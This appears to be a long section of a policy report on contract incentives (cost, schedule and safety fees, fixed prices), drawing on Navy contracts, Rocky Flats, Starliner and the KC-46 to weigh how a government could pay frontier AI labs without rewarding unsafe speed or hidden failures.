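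In the Navy's 1990s contract to develop the F/A-18E/F fighter, formulas based on measured technical performance determined about 35 per cent of the available fee, and officials used their judgment to set the rest. The contractor earned part of the fee for meeting the agreed dates for fatigue tests, which show how an airframe withstands repeated stress. An AI contract could similarly pay the lab to begin its dangerous-capability tests on time, so that delays in training do not leave too little time for them, though the lab could still meet the date with a superficial test.

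### Safety as an element, a gate or a multiplier

A buyer could score safety as one of several elements and add the result to the fee. It could also require the lab to meet a safety threshold before earning any fee, or multiply the rest of the fee by the safety score.

To compare these designs, suppose a careful lab runs the two-month test campaign, finishes on target and scores 100 per cent for safety. A careless lab skips the campaign and scores 60 per cent, but saves $100 million and finishes two months early. If the contract pays $10 million for each month saved, the careless lab earns an extra $20 million for cost and $20 million for speed.

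| Design | Careful lab's fee | Careless lab's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Element: $60 million for cost and schedule at target, plus up to $20 million for safety | $80 million | $112 million |
| Gate with a pass mark of 70 per cent | $80 million | $0 |
| Gate with a pass mark of 60 per cent | $80 million | $120 million |
| Multiplier: $80 million at target, times the safety score | $80 million | $72 million |

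The safety element fails badly because the careless lab gives up $8 million for safety and gains $40 million elsewhere. The element would have to exceed $100 million before the campaign paid for itself. Separate elements can also reward parts of a failed project. On one Navy contract that GAO reviewed, the contractor earned $479,203 for holding a design review on time, although the Navy never received the system it wanted. Representatives of another contractor said they saw the technical incentives as a chance to "make up" what they had lost on cost. A lab could likewise use cost savings to make up for a poor safety score.

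A gate prevents that exchange if the pass mark is high enough. Nine of the Navy contracts for installing ship equipment had something close to a gate, because the contractor could lose up to the whole cost incentive by missing schedule or performance criteria. The contractors met the performance standards on all nine. The threat may have worked, or the standards may have been easy, and GAO could not isolate the effect of any particular incentive. A gate gives the lab no reason to do better than the pass mark. If the lab narrowly misses, the official in charge has to withhold the entire fee, and may prefer to find a reason to let it through.

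The multiplier rewards every improvement, and it makes safety more valuable to a lab that is doing well on cost and speed. But if a large overrun has already reduced the fee to $20 million, a score of 60 per cent costs the lab only $8 million, compared with $32 million at target. Averaging scores can also weaken the incentive. The Navy used a multiplier on a software-support contract. The cost result set the size of the fee pool, and a weighted score covering system availability, software defects, security fixes and punctual releases determined the contractor's share. The contractor averaged only 38 out of 100 in one area but still scored 76 overall, and its weaker performance helped reduce its payment by about $65,000.

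### The reward for hiding failures

All three designs depend on an accurate measure of safety. Suppose a construction contract measures safety by the number of reported injuries. The contractor can lower that number by preventing injuries or by not reporting them, which is often cheaper. Even if managers don't tell anyone to lie, a team bonus for a month without injuries may be enough to keep a worker from reporting a back injury.

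Fee structures that penalize carelessness most heavily also give contractors the most to gain from hiding it. Suppose a contractor with an $80 million fee has had 20 injuries and must report no more than 15 to pass a gate. Hiding five injuries secures the whole fee, which works out at $16 million per hidden injury. If a multiplier instead cuts the fee by 2 per cent for each injury, hiding one is worth $1.6 million. If the 2 per cent cut applies only to a $20 million element of the fee, hiding one is worth $400,000. With the gate, the buyer would also lose the reports it needs to prevent the next accident.

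For this reason, a buyer should use gates only for facts that its own inspectors can establish. It could then apply a multiplier to other safety work that inspectors can observe. Basing the multiplier on the lowest score instead of the average would keep good results in one area from hiding a failure in another.

### Do formulas change what contractors do?

The early evidence was discouraging. *A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience* (Fisher, 1968), a RAND study, found that contractors' frequent cost underruns were not related to the incentive features of their contracts or to better cost control. The contracts also encouraged contractors to overstate their target costs. The Logistics Management Institute reported that six of the most thorough studies then available found no significant correlation between share ratios and cost overruns or underruns. These were weak tests, because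 contractors generally bore a very small share of the cost risk.

In *Examination of Fixed Price Incentive Contracts* (1987), GAO again found no relationship between the share ratio and whether a contract met its target. The report covered 573 later contracts at six defence purchasing offices. Of the 62 with a final price, 33 finished above the target price, 27 below it and two on it.

One likely reason is that contractors have more important goals than the fee on a single contract. The Logistics Management Institute concluded that contractors put growth, reputation and future business first, and would not sacrifice technical performance for profit. The six studies even suggested that contractors ignored incentives that conflicted with the government's interest. A frontier lab may care more about having the most capable model than about $40 million in fees. If so, a safety bonus of that size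 would achieve little, but a badly designed speed bonus would also do less harm than we would expect from the arithmetic.

The Defense Department has been more optimistic about formulas. Its annual report *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015* (2015) says the previous year's data supported using them more widely. But officials are supposed to choose formulas for work where they can set a sensible target cost, and such work would probably overrun less under any type of contract.

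In its 2017 review, GAO could compare costs with targets on 21 contracts and orders. The department expected 15 of them to finish below target, and the combined costs of all 21 to be about 5 per cent, or $30 million, below target. The results ranged from 10.2 per cent under target to 5.4 per cent over. GAO warned that its sample could not represent all incentive contracts, and it had no similar contracts without incentives for comparison. The contractors it interviewed had no precise method for trading one incentive against another. One said the schedule fee was not a main reason for keeping to the schedule.

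The US Department of Defense has been slow to assess how well fixed-price incentive contracts work. By 2019, they accounted for almost half of the $65 billion that the department committed to its major weapons programmes that year. Yet GAO's *Fixed-Price-Incentive Contracts* found that the department had not assessed whether they kept costs and schedules under control. According to GAO, the department gave it a new template in August 2022 for recording the outcome of each contract.

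### Real savings and generous targets

A lab can finish below its target cost without having saved any money. Suppose it privately expects the work to cost $900 million but persuades the buyer to accept a target of $1 billion. It makes no special effort, spends $900 million and earns a fee of $100 million. A lab that found $100 million of efficiencies would earn the same fee, and so would a lab that saved the money by cutting tests.

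The buyer can at least avoid paying for a generous cost target. Raising the target by $100 million increases the lab's fee by $20 million at any final cost within the formula's range. If the lab insists on a target of $1,100 million, the buyer can lower the target fee from $80 million to $60 million, which keeps the lab's pay the same at every cost in that range.

Information about past costs helps more. The Army found that the contractor for a Patriot missile had spent 8 to 15 per cent less than the negotiated cost on earlier fixed-price contracts. It then used past prices to negotiate incentive contracts for 2014 to 2016 that were $860 million below the contractor's first proposals. GAO noted that the 2014 contract might overrun, so the new target was not obviously generous. In another missile programme, an incentive contract required the contractor to reveal what an engine cost, and the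 Air Force saved more than $104,000 per engine on later orders. These savings came largely from cost data, which a buyer could also demand under a fixed fee.

Fisher recommended more competition and better government estimates to lower target costs. Both would be difficult in frontier AI, because only a few labs could bid and they would know the costs far better than the buyer. Better chips and methods could also make an honest target too high within 20 months, and the lab would then collect a reward for progress it had not caused. The buyer could set a provisional target and replace it after the first few months of training, but this would give the lab a reason to spend freely until then.

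### Which AI safety measures could enter a formula?

A measure is suitable if the buyer can check it without relying on the lab, and if the easiest way to improve the number is to make the project safer. Few measures of AI safety fully meet both conditions.

| Measure | Possible use | How a lab could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop a training run in an unannounced drill | Gate | Prepare only the systems it expects inspectors to choose |
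| Days and computing that outside testers receive before each stage | Gate | Give them a weaker version of the model |
| Time to fix known security flaws | Multiplier | Classify serious flaws as minor |
| Number of reported incidents | None | Stop looking for incidents, or stop reporting them |
| Score on a published safety test | None | Train the model to pass that test |
| Whether the model has reached a capability threshold | None | Test the model poorly, so that it seems less capable |

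Inspectors can guard against the distortions in the first two rows by choosing the system for each drill and confirming which version of the model the testers have. There is a precedent for scoring security fixes, which made up 20 per cent of the score on the Navy's software contract. For the last three measures, the lab controls much of the evidence and has the strongest reason to miss the most dangerous failures. The buyer should still collect this information, but should not tie payment to the results.

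A capability threshold can affect the fee even if it isn't part of the formula. If reaching the threshold leads to a two-month pause, the lab in the example loses $40 million through the cost and schedule terms, so it has a reason to test poorly for the threshold. As with an award fee, the buyer could adjust the targets. Adding $50 million to the target cost and a month to the deadline for each month of justified pause would keep the lab's fee at $80 million. Someone other than the lab would have to decide which pauses qualify, because otherwise the lab could have its ordinary overruns excused by calling any delay a safety pause.

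## What happened at Rocky Flats when the contractor was paid to finish early?

The best-known success of the incentive-fee formula came at Rocky Flats, the plutonium plant near Denver where an official had raised a contractor's low safety score in 1991. The US Department of Energy offered Kaiser-Hill a larger fee for tearing the plant down sooner and more cheaply, and the company finished 14 months early. Supporters of the contract credit it with saving about $30 billion. The incentive fee itself probably saved far less, and safety improved much more by some measures than by others.

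### The site and the first contract

Production at Rocky Flats stopped so suddenly in 1989, after almost 40 years, that workers left plutonium in the pipes and equipment. Just keeping the site safe used about two-thirds of its yearly budget of nearly $700 million, according to GAO's *Accelerated Closure of Rocky Flats* (1999). Nobody had closed and cleaned up a whole plant of this kind before. A teaching case by Vested (2023) cites a 1995 Energy Department report that estimated the job at up to 75 years and $37 billion.

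Kaiser-Hill, a joint venture of two engineering firms, took over in July 1995. Its first contract replaced the old award fees with set sums for specific results. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Contractor Incentive Programs* (1997) found that the department at first paid almost $5.6 million for three cost-saving proposals that were not innovative, including staff cuts that the previous contractor had already planned. The department also paid Kaiser-Hill about $6.9 million for meeting performance measures that the auditors considered badly designed.

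Dan and Sandlin (2001), the contract directors for the department's local office and Kaiser-Hill, had a different complaint. In *The Rocky Flats Closure Contract*, they write that the incentives had a strong effect, but that the two sides renegotiated them every year, so Kaiser-Hill pursued annual targets that sometimes conflicted with the needs of the whole project. Both sides wanted a new contract that paid for completing the project.

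### The closure contract of 2000

The new contract took effect in February 2000. These were its main terms:

| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Target cost | $3,963 million |
| Target fee | $340 million, for any cost from $3,963 million to $4,163 million |
| Share ratio outside that band | 70/30, so Kaiser-Hill gained or lost 30 cents per dollar |
| Limits on the cost-based fee | $150 million and $460 million |
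| Target date | 15 December 2006 |
| Schedule fee | $15 million on the target date, rising to $20 million for finishing by 31 March 2006 |
| Schedule penalty | Starts after 31 March 2007 and reaches $20 million a year later |

Kaiser-Hill would reach the maximum fee by cutting costs to $3,563 million, since 340 + 0.30 × (3,963 − 3,563) = 460. Delay was expensive even though the schedule fee was comparatively small, because delay also raised costs. The parties planned on funding of $657 million a year, or about $55 million a month. If work stopped for a month while Kaiser-Hill kept paying everyone, its 30% share of the added cost would reduce its fee by up to $16 million. The schedule terms would cut the fee by another $0.6 million to $4 million, depending on the date.

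The department also held back much of the money. It expected to pay only about half of the target fee in quarterly instalments, which were provisional. Kaiser-Hill would receive the rest once it had met seven physical tests, such as demolishing the buildings, removing the waste and meeting water standards. A large part of this remainder became payable after the first four tests, which covered the most dangerous work. If the department found something unfinished at the end, Kaiser-Hill had to fix it at its own expense.

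Kaiser-Hill accepted the risk of finding contamination in unexpected places. It could ask for a higher target cost only if the total quantities of waste exceeded the contract's estimates. In return, the department promised to supply things that only it could arrange, such as disposal sites and certified waste containers. If the department failed to supply them, Kaiser-Hill could ask for more money or time.

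The safety terms let the department cut the fee for listed kinds of failure. For the worst failures, such as a death the contractor caused, it could take six months' fee, or roughly $25 million at the target fee. It could take up to $2 million for conditions that seriously threatened safety, and up to $250,000 for incidents that suggested a lack of attention to safety.

Few people expected the project to finish on time. In December 2000 Kaiser-Hill estimated that it had about a 15 per cent chance of closing the site by 2006, according to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup* (2001). So the contractor does not seem to have persuaded the department to set an easy deadline.

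### How much did the contract save?

Kaiser-Hill declared the site physically complete on 13 October 2005, and the department agreed that December. The work since 1995 had cost about $7 billion, including an incentive fee of about $510 million on the second contract, according to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup* (2005). The size of the saving depends almost entirely on which earlier estimate one chooses:

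| Earlier estimate | Amount | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, 1995 | $37 billion over 75 years | $30 billion |
| Kaiser-Hill's project managers, 1998, for closure in 2010 | $8.4 billion | At least $1.4 billion |
| Kaiser-Hill's proposal, 1997, for closure in 2010 | $7.3 billion | At least $0.3 billion |
| Target cost of the 2000 contract | $3.96 billion for the remaining work | $0.5 billion, or under $0.4 billion after the extra fee |

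The two estimates for 2010 leave out Kaiser-Hill's first 15 months, so the savings against them were somewhat larger. The last row assumes that Kaiser-Hill cut costs by the $400 million needed to earn the original maximum fee, plus another $129 million that the department rewarded separately.

Witnesses at a Senate hearing in November 2005 compared the final cost with estimates of $35 billion and 70 years, according to Government Executive's *Rocky Flats cleanup contract called model for future federal efforts*. The old plan would have kept a dangerous plant running for decades. Upkeep at two-thirds of $700 million a year for 60 years comes to $28 billion, nearly all of the claimed saving. This is an upper limit, because upkeep would have fallen as buildings came down. Still, the largest saving probably came from the decision to close the site quickly, which the department made before it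 signed the 2000 contract. The first contract may deserve some credit, because Kaiser-Hill developed its plan for a faster closure while working under it.

The $7 billion also leaves out costs that continue after closure. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) put the full cost at about $10 billion in 2005 dollars, including government staff, pensions and decades of monitoring.

### Did workers get hurt more or less often?

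Recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell from 7.6 per 100 full-time workers in July 1995 to a yearly average of 0.9 by the end of 2004, compared with 6.4 in the construction industry. Cases serious enough to result in lost working days fell from 4.6 to 0.2 per 100 workers. Kaiser-Hill's safety director credited better planning, practical training and the attention of senior managers. The contract set limits on both rates, which gave the company some reason to undercount, but under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

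The site's nuclear safety record was more troubling. Violations of its operating safety requirements rose from 27 in fiscal year 1999 to 49 in 2000, the year the closure contract began. Kaiser-Hill was already missing its monthly targets for reducing violations before the contract began, and it met them only once between July 1999 and September 2000. Inspectors reported that workers were changing procedures informally and doing unauthorised work. The department cut Kaiser-Hill's fee by $410,000 in 2000.

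The next year the Department of Energy proposed a further civil penalty of $385,000. Workers had packed drums with more nuclear material than the safety limits allowed, and supervisors were involved in several of the incidents, according to its *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2001). Kaiser-Hill had also ordered 500 drum lids after a quality-assurance officer withdrew approval for the purchase, and all of them were unusable. The department considered most of the individual safety incidents fairly minor but was concerned that they kept happening.

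GAO later concluded that overall safety had improved after 2001, but the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2004) describes three serious incidents in the spring of 2003. In March, air flowed backwards through a ventilation system and spread contamination through several rooms because engineers had not checked their assumptions. A few days later, a badly taped cover came off a contaminated hose. The highest dose to a worker in these two incidents was 330 millirem, well below the US limit of 5,000 a year for nuclear workers.

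In May a fire broke out in a glovebox, a sealed chamber in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Weekly inspections had missed a large amount of combustible material inside, including waste from chemically cleaning other gloveboxes that workers should have bagged and removed. That cleaning method was one of the project's most celebrated innovations, because it let Kaiser-Hill ship gloveboxes whole instead of cutting them up. The fire did little harm, but the department called its potential consequences "extremely significant". It proposed a penalty of $522,500 and found that some safety violations had gone undetected for years.

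The $410,000 in fee cuts and the penalties of 2001 and 2004 total about $1.3 million, or about 0.25 per cent of the incentive fee. Under the share ratio, Kaiser-Hill could earn that back by saving the equivalent of less than three days' spending.

A stoppage was a much larger threat. In fiscal year 2000, unsafe work practices closed a waste-storage building for three months. The rules for describing waste changed before it reopened, so workers had to analyse its contents again before shipping them. Because delay was expensive, the power to stop work probably gave Kaiser-Hill a stronger reason to be careful than the safety terms did. It also gave the company a reason to hide problems from inspectors. The department refused to reduce part of the 2004 penalty because Kaiser-Hill had not entered some violations in its reporting system, though nothing suggests that the company hid them to protect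 the fee.

### What remained in the ground

The contract paid Kaiser-Hill to meet a cleanup standard, so it mattered a great deal who set that standard. An interim agreement required action where soil contained more than 651 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) of plutonium per gram. Local groups thought this limit was far too lax, and an independent study recommended 35. The department and its regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the state of Colorado, eventually chose 50 for the top three feet of soil and, in exchange, allowed more plutonium to remain deeper down. Between three and six feet, action was required only above 3,000 picocuries, and workers then dug until they had removed everything above 1,000.

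Regulators estimated that 50 picocuries would cause one extra cancer for every 500,000 people exposed. They assumed those people would be visiting or working at a wildlife refuge, which Congress had decided the site would become. Environmentalists objected that houses would have required a cleaner site.

Kaiser-Hill would have lost money by volunteering for a stricter standard. It estimated that cleaning one badly contaminated area would cost $35 million at 651 picocuries and $75 million at 35 picocuries. With a 30 per cent share, the extra $40 million could have reduced its fee by $12 million. The stricter standard came from residents and regulators, whose income did not depend on finishing early.

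The department checked the results less thoroughly than it had promised. GAO thought Kaiser-Hill's controls over its soil data were sound, but found that the department had not independently assessed them and had dropped part of a planned check on the company's radiation scans. The checks the department began in 2005 found more contaminated areas, which it then cleaned or planned to clean. A federal health assessment found no public health hazard to neighbouring communities.

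Any harm to workers may take much longer to appear. In 2005 GAO noted a growing number of compensation claims for exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal used at the plant. Many people had worked there during weapons production, so no one can tell from the total whether the cleanup made anyone ill. But the department settled Kaiser-Hill's fee long before anyone could know the full effect on its workers' health.

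### Was it the incentive?

The strongest evidence that the fee influenced Kaiser-Hill comes from 2003. By then the company was confident of earning the maximum, and officials noticed that it had stopped pushing hard to save more time or money. The department raised the maximum by $100 million. Kaiser-Hill then cut costs by a further $129 million and earned $49 million of the increase. Some of those savings might have happened anyway, but one would expect a contractor to ease off once it was sure of its maximum fee.

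Kaiser-Hill shared about $100 million of the fee with its employees, and the department added $30 million. Hourly workers' bonuses depended mainly on the schedule, which could have encouraged shortcuts, though there were also cash awards for safety. At most companies, an incentive fee goes to shareholders. Sharing the fee with workers may help explain why Rocky Flats did better than many other incentive contracts. GAO noted that about half of 27 defence incentive-fee contracts in an earlier review had missed their target price or were likely to.

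Other conditions were at least as important. Colorado officials could take 14 or 30 days to review documents, but they worked quickly and sometimes gave approval the same day. They believed Kaiser-Hill could not otherwise have finished so early. Congress supplied steady funding each year. When other sites could not use their scheduled shipping containers, the department sent the containers to Rocky Flats, a priority it could not have given every site.

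The plant was also easier to clean than people had feared. Plutonium barely dissolves in water and clings to soil, the climate is dry, and thick concrete floors had contained many of the leaks. Denver's economy did not depend on the plant, so few residents fought to keep it open. Both sides could also see whether a building had been demolished. Without agreed standards and reliable funding, they would probably have spent years arguing over changes to the target cost, and the fee would have had little effect.

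One part of the project, packaging plutonium, went badly under the same contract. Kaiser-Hill had just as strong an incentive to save money on this work, but it could not get a new and unfamiliar automated system to run reliably. The system broke down as often as two or three times a day, and the packaging finished more than a year late and at least $50 million over budget.

Hanford, the much larger site that DuPont had built, had similar trouble on a greater scale. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-351* covers both the success at Rocky Flats and the cost overruns and delays at Hanford. The largest project at Hanford was a plant to turn radioactive tank waste into glass. Its contractor, Bechtel, also started with a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract in 2000, but the plant's estimated cost had more than doubled by 2006. Engineers were still designing the plant during construction, and new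 estimates of earthquake risk forced them to revise their work. An overrun that large would normally reduce the fee to its minimum, leaving the contractor no further financial incentive to save money.

Hanford is an imperfect comparison, because building a new plant is a different job from demolishing an old one. Hanford also had safety problems. In December 2005 the Department of Energy proposed a $206,250 penalty against another contractor there, Fluor, for repeatedly breaking rules meant to prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction (*Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty*, 2005). The department's *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy Report* warns that no formula can be applied to every site.

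### How far does this resemble building an AI model?

Training a frontier model is more like the packaging system or the Hanford glass plant than like demolition, because the developer does not know in advance exactly what it will get or which dangers will matter. Kaiser-Hill's side listed avoiding unproven technologies among its methods, according to slides published by the National Academies (2020), but a frontier lab can hardly avoid them.

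The more important difference is that a fee for speed at Rocky Flats also rewarded reducing the hazard, because every drum of plutonium that left made the site safer. An AI model generally becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow, and finishing it early leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Shutdowns at Rocky Flats also usually followed a violation, so it was reasonable for the contractor to lose money. An AI lab that pauses because it found a dangerous ability in testing has done what the buyer wanted, but under the same formula it would lose money for the delay.

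Two of the contract's other terms would be risky for the same reason. Kaiser-Hill bore the cost of unexpected contamination, but regulators could insist on sampling the soil. An AI lab that had to pay for dealing with unexpected dangers would have a reason not to look for them, and a buyer would find it much harder to know where to check. Holding back half the fee until completion would also make it expensive to abandon a dangerous model. Under the example contract with its $80 million fee, a lab paid this way would have received $30 million after 15 months and could lose the remaining $50 million if it then stopped for good.

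A public AI project could still use this kind of contract for work with a known end point, such as building a secure data centre. It could also copy the order of payment at Rocky Flats, where money became available once the most dangerous work was done. The project might, for example, pay an AI lab for security and shutdown systems that work before training begins.

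## Do fixed-price development contracts lead to less testing and thinner safety margins?

Kaiser-Hill kept 30 cents of each dollar it saved at Rocky Flats, whereas a contractor on a fixed price keeps the whole dollar. Any test that the contract does not require therefore reduces the contractor's profit. Tests also take time, and missing a milestone delays payment. Suppose the lab in the example contract receives its fixed price of $1,100 million in five equal payments, and an optional test would cost $10 million and delay one payment by two months. Borrowing $220 million for those two months at 6 per cent a year would cost another $2.2 million. The test would reduce the lab's expected $100 million profit by $12.2 million if the rest of the work continued, and would eliminate the profit if all work had to stop for the two months.

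A fixed-price contract also makes the lab pay for its own failures. Suppose the test might reveal a flaw that would otherwise ruin a training run and cost $200 million to fix. The lab would save money on average by testing if the chance of catching such a flaw were above about 6 per cent. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer would normally pay for both the test and the rework. A fixed-price lab also keeps any savings from good engineering, so it has a reason to find faults early, while they are cheap to fix.

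A fixed price should therefore lead a contractor to test hard for faults it will have to repair, and lightly for faults that will appear only after the buyer has accepted the product. This is a version of the problem Hart, Shleifer and Vishny describe, in which a contractor cuts costs at the expense of quality that the contract doesn't specify. An AI model that passes its acceptance tests but causes harm a year later might cost the lab nothing under the contract.

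### Paying for an unfinished design

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, give a different reason to be wary of fixed prices. In their model, which draws on private construction, the buyer can pay for a comprehensive design before work begins or leave part of it to be settled later. A fixed price gives the builder a strong incentive to save money, but each later change requires a costly renegotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer can ask for the change and pay what it costs. The model therefore favours cost-plus for complex projects, which are expensive to specify in full and likely to need many changes.

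Suppose that partway through an AI contract, outside testers find signs of a dangerous ability that the contract didn't list. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer can order three weeks of extra tests that day. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer must first negotiate a price with the only company that can do the work, and training may continue in the meantime. Bajari and Tadelis's model is about cost rather than accidents, but their argument is stronger when the changes are urgent safety work.

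### Two spacecraft under the same type of contract

NASA's commercial crew programme allows an unusually close comparison. In 2014 the agency gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to develop spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies own the vehicles, and NASA pays for milestones and flights. The prices and results come mainly from NASA OIG's June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, and its *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*.

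| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Agreed date for an operational vehicle | 2017 | 2017 |
| Certified to carry astronauts | Not yet | 2020 |
| Crewed flights by June 2026 | One test flight | 12 missions after certification |

Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, suffered two software errors and an unexpected loss of contact with the ground, according to NASA. Boeing flew a second uncrewed test in 2022. In June 2024 Starliner carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a mission that NASA had planned to last 8 to 14 days. As the spacecraft approached the station, five thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control of its movement. Engineers recovered enough thrusters for it to dock, but NASA decided not to risk bringing the crew home in it. Starliner returned empty after 93 days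 in space, and the astronauts came back on Crew Dragon in March 2025.

SpaceX had serious failures too, but the worst happened on the ground. A Crew Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand in April 2019. According to a reader's comment on Zimmerman's blog post *NASA on Starliner*, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the explosion caused a delay of three or four months and parachute problems caused a delay of as much as 18 months. In January 2020 SpaceX tested its escape system during a launch to show that it could pull a capsule away from a failing rocket. NASA did not require this test, and Boeing relied on a ground-level escape test and analysis.

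So SpaceX tested heavily despite its fixed price, while Boeing failed to produce a safe spacecraft at a price about 60 per cent higher. SpaceX had the advantage of having flown a cargo version of Dragon since 2012. It also sells Crew Dragon flights to private customers, so a reliable spacecraft was worth more to it than NASA's payments alone. In this respect SpaceX resembles the restaurant franchisee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's comparison, whereas a lab building a model that a public project would own would be closer to the manager.

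Boeing had absorbed most of Starliner's extra cost, which passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). That is almost half the original contract price, yet the prospect of such losses did not lead Boeing to find the problems before it put people on board.

### What NASA's investigation found

In February 2026 NASA released its investigation of Starliner's crewed flight, which it classified as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the testing that shows a part can do its job in flight), poor leadership and cultural problems. One root cause, as quoted by SpaceQ, was that NASA's "hands-off contract approach limited insight into the Starliner's development". Another was Boeing's weak systems engineering, including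 its reliance on subcontractors it did not supervise closely enough.

Under the "hands-off" agreements that governed Starliner's early development, NASA's engineers could not comment during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve the comments they did submit, according to passages from the investigation report that Zimmerman reproduces. One of his readers quotes another finding from the report, about a safety margin that was too thin. Starliner's propulsion system was supposed to be able to bring the spacecraft out of orbit even after two faults, but it could not because of a flaw from early development that nobody identified until shortly before the crewed launch.

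The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, published its annual report six days later. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel concluded that the contracts had directly influenced engineering staffing and the approach to verification on both Starliner and Dragon. SpaceQ's summary of the panel's findings reported that Starliner's system validation was incomplete before the crewed flight and that it had no true "iron bird", a ground rig for testing real hardware and software together. These findings are the most direct evidence that fixed prices led to less testing. But the published findings do not show that Boeing left out a particular test to save money, and SpaceX produced a working spacecraft under the same pressures.

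According to the 2026 audit, NASA was also overconfident because of Boeing's long experience and accepted unrealistic launch schedules. Its contract gave it a right to limited access to data from Boeing's flight simulator, but it did not use that right and so never fully analysed the failures in simulation. A public AI project could likewise trust a famous lab too much and leave its contractual rights unused.

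Schedule pressure had several causes. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). He also said that NASA's wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Boeing was paying for most of the delays, which gave it a reason to hurry, but NASA would have wanted a second spacecraft under any type of contract.

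Zimmerman draws the opposite lesson to the investigators'. He argues that SpaceX had the same freedom and succeeded, so the fault lies with Boeing, and NASA should stop buying from companies that do bad work. His comparison is a fair objection to anyone who blames the contract alone. But his policy would be reckless for frontier AI, because the buyer would learn which labs are careless by waiting for one of them to have an accident, and would have very few other labs to turn to.

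NASA has found it hard to give up on Starliner. In 2019 its inspector general questioned $187 million of extra payments to Boeing that were supposed to reduce delays. The 2026 audit questioned another $128 million, because NASA had authorised later Starliner flights before it was clear that they would happen. In September 2026 NASA (2026) announced plans for additional crew missions. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the next flight, without a crew, is due in January 2027 and that Starliner will not carry astronauts again until 2028. A contractor that expects its customer to be this patient has less to fear from a fixed price than the contract suggests.

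### The tanker that lost $9.55 billion

Boeing's KC-46, a US Air Force aircraft that refuels others in flight, shows how large losses on a fixed-price contract can become. The development contract was worth $4.9 billion, according to Shephard Media's *More fiscal pain for Boeing on KC-46A Pegasus and other key programmes*. Everstine (2026) calculated in *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* that Boeing's total overrun had reached $9.55 billion by January 2026. Defense News (2026) gives a less precise figure of more than $8 billion. These totals include losses on building the aircraft as well as designing it.

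Some of this money paid for the kind of rework that a fixed price is supposed to make a contractor care about. Boeing took an early charge of $536 million for fuel system problems that arose as it prepared for and carried out testing, according to Defense Daily's *Boeing Takes $536 Million Charge On Air Force Tanker, Says Schedule Intact*. Boeing, rather than the taxpayer, paid for the repairs.

Other faults reached the Air Force. The crew member who guides the refuelling boom watches it through cameras instead of a window, and the camera system has worked so badly that the Air Force lists it as a Category 1 deficiency. That category covers problems that could kill people or damage aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Records $565 Million Loss on KC-46 Tanker Program* (2026). The Air Force still flies the tanker, and in 2026 it agreed with Boeing to install a replacement system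 sooner, according to U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Boeing accelerate KC-46 upgrades to target readiness*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* reports that Boeing also stopped deliveries for three months in 2025 because of cracks.

A buyer that badly needs a product may accept it with known dangers, and the contractor then has less reason to fix them quickly. A government that had spent a billion dollars on an AI model and feared that a rival was close behind could easily accept the model despite its known dangers. But the KC-46 case doesn't prove that a cost-plus tanker would have been safer, because nobody built one for comparison.

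### Good cost control, weaker tests

NASA's contracts for lunar landers suggest that a buyer can keep the price under control and still neglect testing. SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing the landers at fixed prices. Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs* reports that by March 2026 one contract had grown by about 6 per cent and the other by less than 1 per cent, which is very little for such new technology. Yet the same auditors found that, for the uncrewed demonstration flights, NASA was not following the "test like you fly" principle, which says that a test should match the real mission as closely as possible. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that they also doubted whether NASA was ensuring that astronauts could control SpaceX's lander manually.

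NASA's fixed-price contracts for new spacesuits have gone worse. NASA hired Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace in 2022. Collins left in 2024 because it could not meet the schedule, after NASA had spent $37 million on its work, and Axiom is at least a year and a half late. NASA OIG's *Spacesuit Development Delays Could Impact Artemis Timeline and ISS Operations* concluded that fixed-price service contracts "are not well-suited for developmental efforts" like these. According to Ex Terra's *NASA OIG*, an independent review board found in August 2023 that few of the conditions for a successful fixed-price contract were present, but by then it was too late to change the contracts.

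### Serious failures under cost-plus contracts

Cost-plus contracts have had deadlier failures than Starliner and the KC-46, so those two cases alone are not enough to make a case against fixed prices. North American Aviation built the Apollo command module under a cost-reimbursement contract, so NASA would have paid for extra tests or safer materials. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts. The cabin held pressurised pure oxygen and a great deal of flammable material, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. NASA had not treated the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. According to NASA, the fire led Congress to set up a safety panel the following year, the same panel that later criticised the Starliner contract.

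NASA reimbursed the Apollo contractor's costs and supervised its work far more closely than it supervised Boeing's on Starliner, but neither was enough to ensure safety. Like the buyer at wartime Hanford, NASA was in a hurry, and paying the contractor's costs did not slow its push to reach the Moon by the end of the decade.

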